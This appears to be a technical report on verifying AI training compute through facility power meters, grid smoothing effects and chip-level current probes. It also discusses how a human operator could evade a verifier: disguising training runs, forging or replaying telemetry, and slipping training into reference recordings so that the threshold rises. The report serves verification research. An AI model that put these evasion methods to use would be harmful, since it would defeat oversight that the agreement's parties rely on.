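Researchers were identifying programs from their power use before AI agreements became a reason to do it. In *Catch Me If You Can* (2020), Copos and Peisert measured the power use of a whole rack of a scientific computer and tried to identify the programs running on it. They did not assume they knew how many programs were running at once, so they faced a problem similar to that of a verifier with a rack-level meter.

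Later work had more detailed data. The MIT Supercloud dataset, released in 2021, contains readings from individual GPUs, taken every 100 milliseconds while users ran many kinds of jobs. The 95% accuracy that Ansari cites for recognizing AI training comes from classifiers trained on datasets such as this one. But besides power, the classifiers used network traffic, processor utilization and memory activity, which an outside power meter would not record.

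The classifiers were also trained on data from cooperative users, so they may fail on disguised work. They may also fail on undisguised programs newer than their training data. Ansari adds that accuracy falls when users split training across several cloud providers.

Even a classifier with a real accuracy of 95% would wrongly flag many jobs if large training runs were rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 jobs are large training runs, and the classifier is right 95% of the time both for those runs and for other jobs. It would correctly flag nine or ten runs, but it would also flag about 50 other jobs.

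*Minos* groups programs by how often and how far their power exceeds the chip's rated level, to help operators choose power limits. A program that trains a model can therefore fall in the same group as one that simulates a material if their power spikes are similar.

### Separate meters and declared schedules

A verifier could avoid some of this confusion by metering parts of the site separately. At a site like Meta's, a main switchboard supplies about 1,400 chips, so a run on 8,000 chips would fill about six switchboards. A meter on each of the six would record swings of about 420 kW with no inference mixed in. If the swings stayed in step for hours, they would probably belong to the same run, because separate small runs would normally fall out of step. The verifier could then estimate the run's size from the number of chips those switchboards supply.

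The operator could instead spread the run across all 60 switchboards. Each would then have about 133 training chips with a combined swing of 40 kW, compared with about 90 kW of noise from inference chips whose power draw changes in groups of 72. The verifier could still recover the 2.4 MW swing by adding the 60 readings if the meters' clocks agreed to within a small fraction of a second.

Separate meters would also improve the energy estimate. The verifier could use one value for energy per operation in a training hall and another in a hall that serves users, instead of applying an average to both. In the earlier example of two A100s, giving each chip its own meter reduced β from 1.0 to 0.13. Metering every power panel would give more detail, but a site like Meta's would need at least 576 meters. Even that many meters could not separate two jobs that take turns on the same chips.

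If the operator declared each job's assigned chips, start time, model size and tokens per batch, the verifier could predict what each meter should record. Suppose the operator declares a 70-billion-parameter model with 4 million tokens per batch, running on 8,000 H100s that each perform 400 × 10¹² useful FLOP per second. Each training step should take about 0.5 seconds. If the meters show a three-second cycle, the model or batch may be almost six times as large as declared, or the chips may be running much more slowly. An operator could avoid the mismatch by declaring a false batch size, so the verifier would still need to re-run part of the job.

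The verifier could also ask the operator to pause a declared job for five minutes. If the rhythm continued, it would have to come from something else. The operator could pause a hidden run at the same moment, but power would then fall by more than the declared job could draw. A weekly pause would take up only 0.05% of the job's time.

Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the network in halls that the operator says run only inference. For example, groups of 128 chips could have fast connections within each group but only enough outside bandwidth to send and receive text. The chips could still serve users efficiently, but they could not exchange gradients between groups fast enough to take part efficiently in a large training run.

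## Does power smoothing for the grid remove the signal?

Many data centers now even out their power draw to protect the grid, which also suppresses the regular power swings a verifier would use to detect training. How much of this signal remains depends on the smoothing method and where the verifier measures. Total energy use is a more robust signal, although some smoothing methods inflate it by using extra electricity that doesn't go toward training.

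### Why grids need steadier loads

Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment, but power plants adjust slowly. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) shows a power trace for a 40 MW training cluster in which the load changed at up to 193.7 MW per second when a fault stopped the job. A leading 200 MW gas turbine can change its output by only about 0.5 MW per second, so it would need 80 seconds to follow a 40 MW drop. Meanwhile, the grid's voltage and 60 Hz frequency move away from their normal values, which can damage other customers' equipment.

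Swings that repeat, as they do in synchronous training, can also cause resonance. Like a child's swing pushed at the right moment, parts of the grid respond strongly to small disturbances at certain frequencies. Choukse and colleagues list three ranges:

| Frequency of the power swings | What can resonate |
|---|---|
| Below 1 Hz | Long transmission lines between regions |
| 1–2.5 Hz | Neighboring power plants, or units within one plant |
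| 7 Hz to above 100 Hz | The shafts of turbines and generators, which twist back and forth |

Repeated twisting can weaken a shaft until it breaks. In January 2019, an unstable generating unit in Florida sent slower swings of about 200 MW into the eastern US grid until the unit went out of service. The swings caused no serious disruption, but Choukse and colleagues warn that a large training job could produce much bigger ones.

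### What the rules require

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the grid. Its May 2026 guideline, *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads*, warns about loads that cycle at 0.1 to 2 Hz. That range includes the whole band searched by the training detector that Kimpson and colleagues tested.

The guideline recommends that utilities study possible oscillations before a large load connects and develop requirements to keep such loads from exciting the local grid's natural frequencies. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (You, Lou and Yang, 2026) reports that NERC's guidance points to limits on the size of power swings, including limits that depend on frequency. Utilities are not obliged to adopt any of these studies, requirements or limits, because the guidance is voluntary.

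NERC also recommends high-speed recorders at large loads. It issued an alert the same month with seven essential actions for grid companies, including installing fault recorders, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). Some of these recorders could be fast enough for a verifier, but at the grid connection they would record only the power fluctuations that remain after smoothing.

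Most of the binding rules now in preparation cover ride-through, which means staying connected during a brief grid fault, and would not require a data center to smooth its training cycle. They would prevent sudden drops in load like the one on July 22, 2026, when a transmission line in Northern Virginia had a fault and many data centers switched to backup power. *Large Load Risk* (Henry) puts that drop at roughly 3 GW, while *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) puts it at 3.8 GW.

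The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has also asked about power swings. In June 2026, it ordered PJM, the grid operator for Northern Virginia and much of the eastern United States, to show whether its rules for large loads were adequate. Egan and Choi (2026), who are engineers at PJM, write that FERC asked whether PJM needed ride-through requirements and limits on how fast a load may change. In July, FERC ordered the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to file standards for computational loads, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Directs NERC to Submit Rules Addressing Risks* (2026).

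NERC's first standards for data centers passed their final ballot in October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). In November, NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC (Patel, December 2, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). PJM's September draft, *Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), uses a 50 MW threshold.

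Other grid operators are at different stages:

- Texas already has a ride-through standard. The first facilities built to it were about to open in November, according to Cooper (2026), in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*, who runs the energy company ON.energy.
- California's grid operator proposed limits on ramp rates (how fast power may rise or fall) in CAISO's *Large Load Technical Requirements* (2026). It was still evaluating limits on repeated cycling.

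Individual utilities can impose limits sooner, as a condition of connecting a data center. Jensen and colleagues cite a utility that capped how much of its contracted capacity a data center could add or drop per second. Choukse and colleagues give an example of a frequency-based limit, in which swings between 0.1 and 20 Hz may make up at most 20% of the total energy in the fluctuations.

The type of limit affects how much of the signal remains for a verifier. Under a ramp limit of 10% of capacity per second, a one-second cycle could still swing by 5% of capacity, because power has half a second to rise and half a second to fall. The 5.9-second cycle calculated for Llama 3.1 405B could swing by almost 30%, so a ramp limit alone would leave many slow training cycles intact. A strict limit on swings between 0.1 and 20 Hz would suppress both the one-second and 5.9-second cycles.

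### Filler computation

The quickest method to deploy is software that gives the chips useless calculations while they would otherwise be waiting. Microsoft's version, Firefly, starts matrix multiplications whenever a chip's activity drops and backs off when training resumes. It has to track activity rather than power, checking about every millisecond, because the reliable power counters on Nvidia's chips update only every 100 milliseconds. Choukse and colleagues report that Firefly could raise a chip's power to its rated maximum and slowed training by less than 5%. It also occupied many CPU cores, and a fault in the filler program could crash the training job. Oracle has described a similar system that also relies on a millisecond-scale activity signal.

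Meta chose a simpler design that runs continuously. Its filler program multiplies numbers held in registers, the small stores next to the chip's arithmetic circuits, so it doesn't compete with training for memory. It can draw nearly 800 W on a GB200 by itself. The program also times its own instructions. If they take longer than usual, which suggests that training needs the same circuits, the program stops using those circuits.

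Ardestani and colleagues tested this smoother on a region-scale training cluster and report that it completely removed the training-related pulses from the power trace while slowing applications by less than 3%. This is the strongest evidence that ordinary grid engineering can erase the rhythm at a real site. They don't report how much electricity the filler added or the size of any remaining swing, and a detector might find a cycle too small to notice on a graph.

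Suppose a chip draws 800 W while calculating and 300 W while communicating, and communication takes a fifth of each step, so the chip averages 700 W. If filler keeps it at 800 W throughout, its electricity use rises by 14%. A verifier who attributed all the electricity to training would overestimate the training computation by about the same percentage.

The chip does execute the filler operations, however. At 0.48 pJ each, the ideal figure for 16-bit arithmetic on a GB200, an extra 100 W would power about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or 8% of the chip's peak. An agreement that counted every executed operation would count them toward the threshold, even though they don't help train the model. The verifier also can't assume that all the work in the gaps is useless, because Choukse and colleagues considered filling them with lower-priority jobs. They preferred artificial work because switching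 between real jobs takes time.

### Power control on the chip

Nvidia built power smoothing into the GB200. The operator can set how quickly a chip's power may rise and fall, the minimum power it draws while a job is running, and how long it stays at that minimum after work stops. The chip burns extra electricity to stay above the minimum. Hardware controls the smoothing, so it reacts faster than software and doesn't need adjusting for each job.

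Choukse and colleagues tested a minimum power draw of 65% of rated power on a GB200, using an artificial load that switched on and off. For a more realistic case, they simulated a 90% minimum on the power trace of a large H100 training job. The 90% minimum increased the job's total energy use by 10.5%.

The minimum can be set no higher than 90% of a chip's rated power, so some of the cycle remains. A chip that would normally drop by 30% of its rated power would still drop by 10%, a third of the original swing. If it would normally drop by 80%, an eighth of the swing would remain. If all the GB200s at Meta's 150 MW site ran one job at this setting, their 80 MW load would still swing by about 8 MW, which a facility meter should record easily.

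Short peaks above the rated power add at least another 10% to the range at the chip, though power supplies in the rack usually absorb them. The remaining swing may also be too large for the utility. Choukse and colleagues give the example of a 100 MW job that is allowed to vary by only 10 MW, a limit the chip's controls can't meet by themselves. The operator would have to add filler computation or energy storage, which would shrink the signal further.

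### Capacitors and batteries in the rack

Energy storage charges while the chips wait and discharges while they compute. The chips' power still rises and falls, but the power entering the rack stays nearly level. Choukse and colleagues favor putting storage in the rack, partly because this protects all the equipment between the rack and the grid.

Capacitors react quickly but hold little energy. According to *EasyRider*, the capacitors in Nvidia's GB300 racks can smooth power changes lasting up to about 60 milliseconds. That is too short to bridge the pauses in a typical training cycle, so the racks also rely on the chips' own power controls. Ordinary backup batteries don't remove the cycle either, because they aren't designed to smooth swings lasting seconds.

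*EasyRider* describes a 10 kW prototype from Stanford University that combines a passive filter for fast changes with a battery for slower ones. One of Meta's racks has about five times that power. The researchers tested the prototype on a scaled-down copy of the H100 training trace that Choukse and colleagues published, and on measurements from a small language model training on two old GPUs. The power drawn from the supply never changed by more than 10% of the rated power per second, and variation above 2 Hz stayed below the researchers' target.

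In the two-GPU test, EasyRider used 19% less electricity than filler computation, mainly because it needed no warm-up period. The prototype's parts cost about $3,500. At the same price per watt, the system would add less than 1.25% to the cost of a GB200 rack, so operators may find it attractive.

The battery's control equation shows how much of a slower power cycle would remain after smoothing. For a smooth swing, the reduction follows the same formula used for the coolant-temperature delay, with a time constant of 10 seconds. The last column of the table applies this formula to the 24 MW swing that Meta's GB200s would produce if they all reduced their power by 30%.

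| Length of the cycle | Share of the swing left | What remains of 24 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.6% | 0.4 MW |
| 5.9 seconds | 9% | 2.2 MW |
| 22 seconds | 33% | 7.9 MW |
| 100 seconds | 85% | 20 MW |

Smoothing weakens slow cycles much less than fast ones, and the start or end of a job would still appear as a change lasting about 30 seconds. The one-second training cycle might also remain detectable, because the detector looks for a cycle that stands out from the noise of other work at nearby frequencies, and the battery shrinks both by about the same factor. But the meter's errors and changes in cooling power would not shrink, and they could hide the cycle. Kimpson and colleagues left storage out of their simulations, so the detection rate with storage is unknown.

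### Storage for the whole site

An operator can also install one large storage system where the data center connects to the grid. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (Mohammadi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes batteries at this scale as mainly suited to changes over minutes or hours. Designs that target the training cycle often add supercapacitors, which store less energy but respond faster.

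Ko et al. simulated a 30 MW battery with a 10 MW supercapacitor. The battery mainly handled swings below about 0.2 Hz, and the supercapacitor those above about 0.4 Hz. Together they kept the power drawn from the grid nearly constant, except for brief deviations when a job started. You et al. simulated a similar system on a model of the northeastern grid. The range of frequency variation in the worst-affected generator fell from 15.1 to 1.3 thousandths of a hertz.

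Both results come from simulations, and the second measures the benefit to generators, not how much of the training rhythm would remain at a meter. But they suggest that a verifier who relied on measurements at the grid connection could lose most of the signal, even while power inside the site still swung at full strength.

### Effects on the amount and the kind of work

Battery storage makes it harder to identify the kind of work a hall is doing but hardly affects the estimate of how much it does. For the hall that alternates between 10 and 6 MW, a battery could hold the grid supply at about 8 MW by discharging 2 MW during the high phase and charging during the low phase. If charging and discharging are each 97% efficient, as Ko and colleagues assume, the losses come to less than 1% of the hall's electricity. Any difference between the energy stored at the start and end of a month would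 also have little effect on that month's total.

Filler computation and chip-level controls affect both estimates, because they make the chip itself draw more power.

| Method | Training rhythm at the grid connection | Closest point to the grid with the full rhythm | Total electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler computation | No visible pulses in Meta's cluster | None | 14% higher in the example above |
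| Minimum power on the chip | At a 90% minimum, a drop of 10% of rated power remains | None | 10.5% higher in a simulation |
| Battery in the rack | 1.6% of a one-second swing, by calculation | Between the battery and the chips | Small losses |
| Storage for the site | Nearly gone in simulations | The site's side of the storage | Small losses |

A level power trace is therefore not evidence against training at a site. It isn't evidence of cheating either, since an honest operator may need to smooth its power draw to get a grid connection.

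### Where a verifier could measure

If the energy storage is at the site's boundary, the verifier can move the meter to the data center's side of it. At Meta's site, for example, meters on the main switchboards would record the power swings before a site-level battery smoothed them.

The verifier could instead put a second meter on the storage. At every moment, the site's power equals the grid power plus whatever the storage is discharging. In the 8 MW example, the grid meter would show a flat line while the storage meter swung between 2 MW of charging and 2 MW of discharging. The storage meter alone would reveal the rhythm, but the verifier would need both meters, with closely matched clocks, to reconstruct the hall's full power draw.

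Storage inside the rack makes metering harder. A clamp on the rack's input cable would record only the smoothed power, so the meter would have to go between the battery and the chips, inside equipment that the operator may not want anyone to open. The battery's management system already measures its current, but those readings come from the operator's equipment.

The verifier could look for a rhythm by metering a small sample of Meta's 2,300 or so compute racks, because synchronized chips pause together. If each of the 36 chips in a rack drew 300 W less during a pause, the rack's power would fall by about 11 kW. If a training run used a tenth of the site's racks, a random sample of 30 racks would have a 96% chance of including at least one used by the run. The verifier could use these meters to identify the kind of work and a meter at the grid connection to estimate the amount.

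Smoothing in software or on the chip is the hardest case because the chip itself draws steady power, so even a meter on its supply cable can't recover the original cycle. The verifier could ask the operator to turn off smoothing for a few minutes on the racks behind one switchboard. The resulting swing of around 420 kW would be 0.3% of the site's capacity, which is probably small enough for the grid to tolerate. Meta's smoother has a single on/off setting, though changing it might require restarting the job.

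The operator controls the software and would know when the test was taking place, so the test depends on the operator's cooperation and would give weaker evidence than an independent meter behind a battery. But the verifier could also compare average power with smoothing on and off to measure how much electricity the smoothing uses. The verifier could then correct the site's energy total, if the smoothing settings stayed the same between tests.

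Asking the operator to pause a declared job for five minutes would still work with rack batteries like EasyRider's, because the power drawn from the grid would settle at its new level within about half a minute. If a filler program runs all the time, the operator would have to pause it too, or the chips might keep drawing hundreds of watts each after training stops.

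## What do sensors on individual chips show?

A sensor on one chip's supply cable can record events too short for a building meter to detect, including the moment a training run updates the model's parameters. In studies from 2026, software used such recordings, or the chips' own telemetry, to recognize almost all ordinary training. It was less reliable when the training was disguised in a way that was new to the software. A different method, which compares a chip's current with recordings of its declared work, detected every hidden training episode in a small test.

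These results come from measurements of real chips, whereas Kimpson and colleagues simulated the power data for their facility-level detector. But each experiment with an external sensor used only one chip.

### What a probe on the cable records

Both experiments with external sensors used a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that closes around a power cable. A changing current in the cable produces a changing magnetic field, which creates a voltage in the coil, but a steady current produces no voltage. The coil in these experiments responded to fluctuations between 34 Hz and 30 MHz, so it could not measure average power. A verifier would still need an ordinary power meter to estimate the amount of computation.

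A training cycle that repeats once a second is also far below 34 Hz. But a chip's current has a fast ripple, which gets stronger and weaker as the work changes. Software can follow the strength of the ripple by calculating

e = √(average of i² over 2 milliseconds)

where i is the fluctuating part of the current. This gives 500 values of e a second, and a training step appears as a rise and fall in them.

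Unlike inference, training includes a backward pass and a parameter update. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that the update was the most recognizable part of training. Because the chip mostly moves data during an update, its current becomes quieter and fluctuates at different frequencies. The stages of training differed most clearly below 200 Hz.

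In one set of recordings, an update took about 1% of a five-second trace, or 50 milliseconds. A facility meter that took ten readings a second would average the update with at least 50 milliseconds of other work, and small timing differences between racks would blur it further. The probe took almost ten million readings a second, so it recorded the update in about half a million readings.

Power smoothing could make the update harder to see even with sensors on the chip, because it runs filler calculations when the arithmetic circuits would otherwise be doing little work. None of the studies in this section reports a test with smoothing on.

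### Recognizing training from current

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped their probe to an H200, an Nvidia chip of the same generation as the H100, and recorded 930 five-second traces of ordinary work:

- 510 traces of training, using 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters
- 170 traces of inference with the same models
- 250 traces of other work, such as sorting, matrix multiplication and sitting idle

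They then trained two random forests, which are classifiers that combine the votes of many decision trees. The first decided whether a trace came from AI work, and the second decided whether that work was training or inference. Both used 30 measurements of each trace, such as how much of the fluctuation fell in each frequency range. None of the measurements depended on the overall size of the current.

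The researchers repeatedly trained the classifier on about four-fifths of the models and tested it on the rest. It classified 97% of the traces correctly. Labeling every trace "training" would have been correct 55% of the time.

For each model, the training and inference recordings used the same batch size and differed only in the task, which made the test stricter. But the inference recordings included only forward passes like those in prefill and did not include decode. The chip also repeated a single workload throughout each recording, whereas a chip serving users may switch between prefill and decode many times in five seconds.

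The classifier was still about 95% accurate with a slower probe that took 38,000 readings a second. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals of this kind to recover the design and parameters of neural networks. They did not test how much less a slower sensor would reveal, but it would probably reveal less, which could make operators more willing to accept it.

### Recognizing training from telemetry

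In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took readings far less often but of more signals. Once a second, they recorded nine telemetry signals, including power, temperature, clock speed, memory use and data traffic. Their data covered 1,404 runs, totaling about 117 GPU-hours, on nine types of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Some runs used up to eight GPUs.

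One reading a second can't show the individual stages of a one-second training step. The classifier instead used 30-second windows, identifying the work partly from average power, memory use and how the signals changed together. It was right 98.2% of the time, and almost as accurate with five-second windows.

The nine signals also helped the classifier work on new hardware. The researchers trained it on eight types of GPU and tested it on undisguised work on the ninth, repeating this for each type, and it was always at least 99% accurate. A classifier trained on only one type was less accurate, sometimes below 50% when trained on a consumer chip and tested on a data-center chip. A verifier would therefore want recordings from many kinds of hardware.

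The 98.2% and 97% figures don't show that telemetry is better than a probe. The telemetry classifier only had to separate training from everything else, while Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier had to distinguish three categories. The two studies also used different workloads and held out different things for testing.

The telemetry classifier flagged about 3% of the windows that contained no training. A day has 2,880 half-minute windows, so at that rate a chip that did no training would produce about 88 false flags a day. A verifier could raise the threshold, but the classifier would then miss more training.

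Telemetry has a more serious weakness, because an operator who controls the software can forge the readings. The operator could also record a chip during permitted inference and replay those readings while the chip trained a model. No improvement to the classifier would solve this, since it would receive perfectly genuine readings of the wrong work. Rahman and Tajdari list three protections their method would need:

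- a way to read the counters that the operator can't tamper with
- signed messages that the operator can't alter or replay
- a guarantee that the chip runs the real monitoring software

They say the remaining hardware-security problem is to build these protections. The method is easier to use when a cloud company monitors its customers, because customers who rent chips don't normally control the software that reads the chips' counters. An international verifier can't rely on this, because the cloud company might be the party it is checking.

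A verifier could detect some forged readings by comparing the total power reported by a rack's chips with a meter on the rack. Rahman and Tajdari similarly compared telemetry with smart-plug readings during 49 workloads on a desktop computer. A rack meter would expose readings with the wrong total, but not replayed readings if the operator adjusted the hidden work to use about the same power.

### Disguised training

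Both studies also tested training that the researchers had disguised as other work. The next table gives results for disguises the classifier had not learned from, except where noted. Gargiulo and Kulp's ranges mainly reflect differences between models, and Rahman and Tajdari's reflect differences between disguises.

| Detector | Hardest disguises detected | Other disguises detected |
|---|---|---|
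| Gargiulo and Kulp, trained on ordinary work | 30–74% | 74–100% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, also trained on other disguises | 48–88% | At least 99% |
| The same, with an extra test for the update | 98–100% | Not needed |
| Rahman and Tajdari, also trained on other disguises | 43–87% | 59–100% |

Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise, and the classifier detected an average of 92% of the disguised training. The disguises that were hardest to detect came from an attacker who could inspect an earlier version of the classifier. After a new version was trained on examples of a disguise, it detected all training disguised that way in their tests, so the main danger is a disguise the verifier has never recorded.

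The extra test checks for the brief dip in current during an update. Gargiulo and Kulp set its threshold so that it added no false alarms on their ordinary recordings, but it added some on recordings they hadn't used to set the threshold. They also designed the test after seeing which disguise their classifier missed, so a different disguise might defeat both the classifier and the test.

Disguising the training also reduced its throughput by 28% to 69% on the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the slowdown. A run that would normally take 100 days would take between 139 and 326 days. The disguise that was hardest to detect also limits how freely training can change the model, so it may be less useful for building a frontier model than for adapting an existing one. But these drawbacks apply only to the disguises they tried, and an operator might find one with smaller drawbacks.

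### Comparing a chip with its declared work

Scher and Thiergart's baseline method compares a chip's activity only with that chip's approved work. Unlike a classifier, it doesn't have to recognize every form of training, including training disguised in ways nobody has thought of yet. To hide training, an operator would have to make it look like the particular work they declared, which should be harder than making it look unlike ordinary training.

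Tom Kimpson tested this idea in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026). He used the same kind of probe to record 23.4 hours of current from an H200, at about 200,000 readings a second. The declared work was prefill and decode with a small language model (168 million parameters), plus idle time. The chip also ran training, some of it open and some hidden in several ways, but the software that checked the current learned only from recordings of the declared work.

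The software divided the recordings into five-second windows and calculated 25 measurements for each. It then used a method called an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random values. An unusual window ends up alone after only a few splits. The score is

s = 2^(−h/c)

where h is the average number of splits needed to isolate the window and c is the number expected for a data set of that size. A window that needs exactly the expected number scores 0.5, and more unusual windows score closer to 1.

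Kimpson used a second set of recordings of declared work to set the threshold at 0.629, the score that 5% of their windows exceeded. By the formula, the software flagged any window it could isolate in less than about two-thirds of the expected number of splits. To reduce false alarms, it started a new window every second and raised an alarm only when it had flagged three of the last five windows.

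On a separate test day, the chip ran 188 scorable episodes of hidden training, each lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes, during periods declared as inference. The software detected all of them. An alarm was already on at the start of 47 episodes. For the others, the median delay between the first training step and the alarm was 3 seconds.

There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and ran declared inference for less than half an hour. Half an hour without a false alarm is consistent with a true rate of up to about six an hour. The test day included no declared prefill, an important part of inference, so the false-alarm rate for prefill is unknown.

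Hidden training and declared work had similar scores. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while the hidden runs, open training and non-AI work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The hidden run that most resembled declared work scored as low as 0.658, only 0.029 above the threshold. The tests did not include the disguise that had worked best against Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier, and none of the hidden runs was designed to defeat this method.

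### How classifiers performed on the same recordings

Kimpson also trained classifiers on examples of training, inference and other work. The main one also detected all 188 episodes, but it raised three false alarms in the half hour of declared inference. This was a favorable test, because the classifier was trained on data from the same chip it monitored.

Classifiers did much worse with recordings made for another study. Kimpson built two from the data that Gargiulo and Kulp had published and tested them on his own:

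- The first had learned only from ordinary work. It rarely mistook declared prefill for training, but it missed one of three disguised runs completely.
- The second had also learned from disguised training. It caught all three disguised runs, but it labeled all of the declared prefill as training.

A verifier could not have known from the original data which mistake to expect. The difference might come partly from the equipment, since the two studies sampled and filtered the current differently.

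### Faulty reference recordings

The comparison method depends on its reference recordings. The software learns what declared work looks like from one part of them, and the other part is used to set the threshold for flagging a window. An omission can cause very different errors depending on which part it affects.

| Declared work in the reference | Hidden training on the test day | Declared work on the test day |
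|---|---|---|
| All three kinds for learning, decode and idle for the threshold | All 188 episodes detected | One alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Decode only for both | Alarm already on at the start of 164 episodes | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Decode only for learning, decode and idle for the threshold | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms |

In the second case, the software had never learned to recognize an idle chip, so it raised an alarm almost every time the chip was idle. Such a monitor is useless, but the verifier can at least see that something is wrong.

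The third case is more dangerous because the monitor would have appeared to work perfectly while missing the hidden training. The software still rated idle time as unusual, but idle time was now included in the data used to set the threshold. This increased the threshold from 0.569 to 0.786, above the scores of the hidden training, so the monitor raised no alarms.

An operator could also cause this kind of failure deliberately by running training while the verifier made the reference recordings. The threshold recordings lasted about 28 minutes in total. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to them, the software stopped detecting one of the hidden runs. This happened because the threshold is set so that 5% of these recordings can score above it, and the added training made up 5% of them.

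Adding training to the recordings that the software learned from had a similar effect, because training then counted as normal. Adding about four minutes of ordinary training to almost an hour of declared work was enough to hide another run of the same kind. The run that had most resembled declared work was harder to hide this way, because the recordings had to contain more training than declared work.

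### Witnessed recordings and test runs

The verifier therefore has to be sure that the chip runs only declared work during the reference recordings. Scher and Thiergart propose that an inspector review the code during the recordings. The inspector would learn valuable secrets, so Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could live at the site for a time with limited contact with their home country.

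The operator might not have to show an inspector sensitive requests. Scher and Thiergart expect a chip's readings to depend little on what users ask, so an inspector could record the readings while a model answers questions about sports and use them as a reference when the model later handles sensitive requests. This needs testing, because the values in a matrix can greatly affect how much power a chip draws.

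Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could instead make the recordings on its own chips. The operator then couldn't insert training, but the recordings would have to match the operator's chips closely. Kimpson used one chip for everything, so his results don't show whether recordings from one chip would match another closely enough.

A good reference also needs recordings from several days. In one of Kimpson's checks, the reference was about four minutes of a single decode run, and the software flagged 29% of decode windows from other days, compared with 11% from the rest of the same run. With his full reference, which covered several sessions, it flagged only 5 of 850 decode windows. Each was the first window of a run, when the work was just starting.

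The verifier can check whether a monitor still works by asking the operator to run some training openly. In Kimpson's recordings, the working monitor flagged all of the open training. The silent monitor in the table's last row flagged 0.17% of it, so a short test run would have exposed the problem.

But passing this test doesn't show that the monitor can detect disguised training. After Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the threshold recordings, the monitor missed the hidden run but still flagged more than 99% of open training. The verifier also needs test runs that closely resemble the declared work, so it still has to develop realistic disguises. And it should test declared work that isn't in the reference recordings, to find out how often honest operation causes an alarm.

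Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when they compare a warhead's measurements with those recorded from a reference warhead, called a template. The comparison is useful only if the template is genuine.

### What an alarm means

A classifier raises an alarm when a chip seems to be training a model, while the comparison method raises one when the chip is doing anything unlike its declared work. When Kimpson's chip ran undeclared non-AI calculations, the comparison method was correctly in alarm 99.8% of the time, and his classifier correctly raised no alarms.

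Training and non-AI work had similar scores, so a higher score isn't stronger evidence of training either. The software also flagged a run that did every step of training but then discarded the updates, so an alarm doesn't prove that any model changed.

Kimpson compares such an alarm with an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but doesn't establish a violation. The cause could be a new version of the operator's software, a repair or an undeclared training run. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could first ask for an explanation, then carry out a focused investigation and, if doubts remain, demand more intrusive checks or a temporary pause. The verifier could also re-run the work that the operator says caused the alarm, just as it might already re-run work to narrow the energy bound.

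This method suits an agreement that requires operators to declare everything they run. If the agreement bans only large training runs, an operator is free to run an undeclared physics simulation, and investigating the resulting alarm will waste both sides' time. The verifier could use a classifier to decide which alarms to investigate first, but the classifier might rank a disguised training run last.

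### From one chip to 80,000

The declared work in Kimpson's study covered three activities on one chip, using a model more than 2,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. A commercial site might serve dozens of models, each with its own software settings and changing numbers of users. The verifier would need reference recordings for all of them and might have to repeat some after every major software update. With more kinds of declared work, hidden training may also become easier to mistake for one of them.

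Training across thousands of chips might be easier to detect, because the chips also pause to exchange results. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of the disguised training that used several GPUs. But those tests used at most eight GPUs, and their telemetry included signals that an electrical current probe doesn't record.

A site about the size of Meta's would need 80,000 probes to cover every chip. At Kimpson's sampling rate, with two bytes per reading, they would produce about 32 gigabytes of data a second. A small processor beside each probe could calculate the 25 measurements on the spot, so most of this data would not need to be sent elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart estimate that mass-producing chip sensors could take months to years, although the technology is not especially new.

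Installing the sensors could be harder than producing them. The H200 in these experiments is a plug-in card with its own power cable, but the probe still missed the current that the card drew through its slot. Baker and colleagues expect that measuring each chip precisely in other servers could require inserting a device between the chip and its power supply.

If every chip raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, 80,000 chips would raise about 9,000 an hour. A large hidden run should still stand out, because it would affect thousands of chips at once for days or weeks. But a software update could do the same, so the operator would have to declare updates in advance.

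The verifier could monitor a random sample of chips instead. If a hidden run uses a fraction f of the chips, the chance that n probes include at least one of them is about 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. For a site with 80,000 chips, this gives roughly the following numbers:

| Chips in the hidden run | Probes for a 95% chance | Probes for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 29 | 44 |
| 800 | 300 | 460 |
| 80 | 2,900 | 4,500 |

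These are the chances of monitoring a chip in the run, not of detecting the training on it. The verifier would also want several of the run's chips in the sample, since a single alarm could easily be false. At Kimpson's overall false-alarm rate, 300 probes would produce about 34 false alarms an hour. A hidden run on 800 chips would affect only about three of the probes, though it would trigger them repeatedly.

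Sampling also works only if the operator doesn't know which chips have probes, because it could otherwise run the hidden training on the rest. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends short-notice, randomly timed inspections with random sampling. A verifier could likewise move its probes to randomly chosen chips at random times and with little notice. It could also put an identical sealed box on every cable, with working probes in only a few hundred of them.

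Moving the probes also creates a problem for the comparison method if each chip needs its own reference. The verifier would then have to record several days of declared work every time it moved a probe, and the operator would know where the probe was. Moving probes at short notice would be practical only if recordings from one chip also worked for others of the same type, so the next experiment should compare many identical chips, ideally while they train one model together.

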